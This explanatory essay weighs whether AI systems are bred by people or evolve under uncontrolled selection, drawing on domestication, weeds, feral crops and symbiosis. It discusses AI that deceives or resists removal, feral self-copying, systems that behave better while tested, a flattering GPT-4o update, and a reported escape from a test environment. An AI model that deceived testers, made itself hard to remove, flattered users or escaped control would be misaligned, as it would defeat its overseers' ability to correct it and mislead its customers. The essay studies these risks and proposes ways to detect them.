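When a wholesaler renews the contract for its AI system, it helps decide which AI systems become common, much as a farmer shapes a flock by choosing which ewes to breed from. As long as people make these choices, AI may stay useful to them, because a system that nobody wants will leave few successors. This protection is weaker if a system can influence the choice, for example by persuading customers to keep it or by becoming hard to remove. In an 1863 article, Butler predicted the worst case, in which people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

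Breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so it is a kind of natural selection in the broad sense. The dispute is about which traits to expect when people choose what is copied.

### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to take the choice out of people's hands. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues roughly as follows:

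1. Many different AI systems will exist, and new ones will resemble old ones because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever works.
2. Companies and armed forces that check every AI decision will fall behind those that do not, so people will hand over more and more control.
3. Systems with weaker constraints will often perform better. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of an agent that must never break the law, and some others.
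4. Systems that deceive people, gain influence or resist removal will therefore spread, even if nobody wanted those traits.

The last step can work without deceit. Suppose that each year, every 100 deployments of system A lead to 50 new ones, and customers remove 50. System B is less popular, so every 100 deployments lead to only 40 new ones, but it is so hard to separate from customers' records that they remove only a third of its deployments. If each system started with 100 deployments, after ten years A would still have 100, but B would have about 191.

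Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that puts somebody out of work often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI that helps people to build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. A combine harvester that replaces farm workers could be selfish by this definition, so selection could favour selfishness in this sense without favouring systems that seek power.

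The argument requires only that later versions of an AI resemble earlier ones, not that AIs reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports this with simulations in which selection acts on things that have no offspring.

### The reply from dogs and crops

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions but argue that Hendrycks's conclusion holds only for blind selection, which nobody plans. People have selected many breeds of dog for obedience and low aggression. When a dog attacked someone, they often killed it or prevented it from breeding. This strong selection produced nearly the opposite of selfishness.

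Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated. AI models are domesticated because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality as some people have bred dogs for fighting.

Biologists disagree about how much control domestication requires. One critic remarked that a proposed definition erases the line between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people, such as house sparrows. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept this, though Spengler helped to write the definition. Darwin described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Buying an AI system is usually more like this; the wholesaler,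 for example, wants correct invoices and has no plan for the future of AI.

Hendrycks can reply that a market may produce a result that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became safer while airlines competed. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, and therefore many more ways to fail. Airline passengers also hear about crashes, and investigators work out the causes. Competition is less likely to favour safety when customers cannot find out about failures.

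### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and set the criteria, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think even the breeder scenario is risky. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that animal breeders have selected for traits that do not affect their control over the animals. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. But developers select AI for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape.

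Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. This is good evidence that greater ability need not produce a drive to escape. But a chess program can only play chess, while an agent that can write code, send emails and rent servers already has skills that would help it evade control.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which can leave rare but catastrophic faults undiscovered. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If a million copies then do ten tasks a day each, they will fail about 100 times a day.

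Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but an advanced AI might recognise a test and behave better until it is over, which a dog cannot do. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. However, a slight selfish tendency that arose by chance would be enough to start the process. They argue more convincingly that the tendency would then have to grow over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it.

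### Weeds, feral crops and products that people regret buying

Some weeds have evolved to resemble crops because farmers tried to get rid of them. Barnyard grass often has spreading, reddish stems, which make it easy to spot in a rice field. Farmers pulled up the plants they recognised, and those that looked more like rice survived to set seed. One form now grows upright and green and is hard to tell from rice until it flowers. Rye probably began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley, and farmers started to grow it deliberately only later.

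Farmers did the selecting in these cases, but they were not breeding the weeds in any useful sense, because the weeds reproduced on their own and the result was the opposite of what the farmers wanted. Safety tests could have a similar effect on AI by removing only the faults they detect. But an AI that passes still needs somebody to copy it, so developers who discover a fault later can stop making copies, whereas a rice farmer can't stop barnyard grass from reproducing in the same way.

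Going feral means regaining control of reproduction. Much of the weedy rice that troubles farmers descends from cultivated rice. Cultivated rice keeps its ripe grains until people harvest them, while weedy rice drops them and sows itself. One reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, and suggested that a feral AI might also stay fairly docile.

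Feral populations may lose mainly the traits that interfere with reproduction. That would explain why feral dogs still wag their tails, which barely affects their breeding, while feral rice has gone back to dropping its grains, because a plant that keeps them has no offspring without a farmer. Feral AIs would probably lose the habit of asking permission early on, because copies that waited for an answer would spread more slowly.

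Attempts to eliminate feral AI could make it harder to control. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria alive. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. However, a fungal disease has driven dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians to extinction.

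People can also choose a product that harms them. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and many smokers who keep buying them wish they could stop. Boudry regards this as people breeding a product for profit, so that calling the product selfish adds nothing. That seems right about who is responsible, but it means the people doing the choosing can be a company whose interests conflict with its customers'.

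The company may not be choosing very closely either. According to *The sterile society*, recommendation systems and language models can update their criteria for success from users' behaviour, without a person identifying what works. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had rewarded flattery in individual answers, although few would have asked for a flattering model.

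In the 2022 preprint *Non-biological 'paralife' and its ongoing transition*, the biologist Rice treats all useful products as close to being alive. Rice defines life as a system that can perform seven functions for itself, including obtaining energy and raw materials, controlling production and assembling the result. "Paralife" induces something else to perform them. A virus does this to a cell, and Rice argues that a hand tool does it to people, because they make more of a tool when they think it is useful.

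Boudry and Friederich object to this way of talking. They argue that one could equally say a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears, when the breeders' taste is enough to explain the ears. Their objection works for a hammer, which does nothing to change its owner's opinion of it, but is weaker for a chatbot that can discuss with a customer whether to renew the subscription.

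### Can selfish traits build up if developers keep redesigning AI?

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because many generations could pass in a short time. But developers can change a great deal between generations by retraining models, borrowing methods from rivals and sometimes starting again with a new design. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI a poor example of Darwinian evolution, which usually builds on small inherited differences within separate lines of descent.

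An unwanted trait builds up if competition strengthens it faster than developers remove it. Suppose competition makes a deceptive tendency 10% stronger in each generation. If developers then remove half of it, each generation has 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 times as much as the last, and only about 5% remains after five generations. If they can detect and remove only a twentieth, the factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the tendency is about 55% stronger after ten generations. Redesign is therefore a good answer to Hendrycks's argument only for faults that developers can detect.

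Some AI research uses the language of natural selection for what is breeding. *DarwinX* (2026) describes evolving agent software "through natural selection", but versions survive based on their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Boudry makes the same point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and archives the results. Its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions have offspring.

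Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, is a better example of blind selection. Small programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody scores them. Parasites evolved that used other programs' instructions to copy themselves, and then programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Tierra shows that selfish traits can arise in software when nobody controls reproduction, but it shows this only for very simple programs in a closed environment.

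A third possibility is that AI itself chooses. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants from "Lamarckian" evolution, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones learned, and from agent-directed evolution, in which an agent decides where to search for improvements. Boudry and Friederich expect a highly capable, independent AI to plan its own development rather than leave it to blind selection. This counts against Hendrycks's prediction but is not very reassuring, because people would lose control of the choice either way.

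### Could people and AI become one individual?

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg ask whether dependence between people and AI could eventually join them into a single unit, as the ancestors of mitochondria merged with another cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI acts as the information hub. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier mergers also reduced the partners' autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life.

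A person and an AI that depend closely on each other form a new individual only if they reproduce as a unit and their offspring inherit the features of the combination. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests this could happen without any change to human biology if each child received an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Some combinations of person and AI might then have more children than others, and those children would inherit features of both the person and the AI.

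Firms may be a more likely route. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. That could change if a firm stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making in AI that people could copy elsewhere. The copy would recruit new staff, forming a descendant of the old firm. Rainey expects such firms to select and keep employees partly for their willingness to follow the AI's routines. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also treats organisations as the units that might replicate.

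Most firms that use AI today get a standard system from a vendor, so they are more like the bobtail squid, which collects its bacteria from the sea. A wholesaler that opens a branch with a copy of its own AI and two years of notes is closer to an aphid, which inherits its bacteria from its mother. But the branch manager and staff still come from outside, so the branch inherits only part of the combination.

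People might not be in charge of the new individual. Rainey points out that mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that started the process will do better. The comparison is useful, but a hundred human generations take about 2,500 years, so people will not evolve into anything like mitochondria soon. They could, however, lose skills within one generation of employees.

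### Which partner can leave?

A dependent partner keeps some control if it can withdraw from a bad arrangement. Soybean plants supply less oxygen to root nodules whose bacteria stop providing nitrogen, and those bacteria then multiply less. A firm that can cancel a poor AI system similarly affects which systems spread.

The firm gains by switching to another supplier only if

yearly benefit × years it expects to benefit > cost of switching

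Suppose the wholesaler plans five years ahead and switching to a rival system would cost £10,000. It will stay with its present system unless the rival is worth over £2,000 a year more. A few years later, the staff who knew how to order stock have gone, and only the present system can interpret the records. Switching would now cost £100,000, so the rival would have to be worth over £20,000 a year more. The wholesaler still chooses its AI, but its choice has much less influence on what vendors make.

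The wholesaler could come to depend on the AI even if it had never been much better than the staff it replaced. The wasp *Asobara tabida* may likewise need *Wolbachia* only because the wasp adapted to its presence. Firms can limit this dependence by keeping records in common formats and keeping some staff who can do the work, but both cost money that a competitor might save.

The vendor usually gains the bargaining power, not the AI. The vendor can raise the price or retire the model, and if it has a thousand similar customers, it loses only 0.1% of its sales when one leaves. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is safer because nobody can withdraw its copy, but it still needs hardware and someone to maintain the system.

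A firm that can easily change suppliers may still be unable to work without AI. It can then favour the better systems but cannot eliminate a fault that all the systems share. If every available AI flattered its users, for example, switching would not reduce flattery. Only a regulator, or a customer who could manage without AI, could still influence that trait.

### What evidence would settle it?

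Some observations could distinguish breeding from selection that people do not control:

| Observation | What it would suggest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A trait disappears soon after developers start selecting against it | Breeding | OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's flattering update within days |
| A trait keeps growing over many generations although developers and buyers try to remove it | Selection like that of crop-mimicking weeds | No clear example |
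| Unordered copies keep making more copies, which inherit differences that affect their success | Feral AI | Short chains in experiments, on researchers' orders |
| Customers keep a system because of its influence on them, even when a rival would serve them better | Partial loss of control by buyers | Suggestive cases, such as the users who campaigned for the return of ChatGPT 4o |

Current AI mostly fits the breeding view. In records of models on Hugging Face, changes between parent and child models tend to go in consistent directions, as one would expect if developers were adapting them to particular uses. But those records rely on developers' own labels, so they would not show a gradual increase in a trait that developers could not see.

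Müller and colleagues argue that the transition to an ecosystem may be close, because AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instruction and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. The second claim overstates what happened in Palisade's tests, where the researchers ordered the break-ins and owned the targets. A reader of Boudry's later essay cited a stronger case, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That was a real loss of control, but a feral population would also need copies that kept reproducing and passed on their differences.

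In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system can evolve. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not only the model's abilities.

Vendors could test directly whether an AI influences buyers' decisions to keep it. At contract renewal, they could randomly assign some customers to decide with the AI's advice and others without it, and give both groups the same cost and performance figures. If the first group renewed more often, the AI would be affecting its own chances of being copied. A year later, the vendors could check whether those customers were better off for having kept it.
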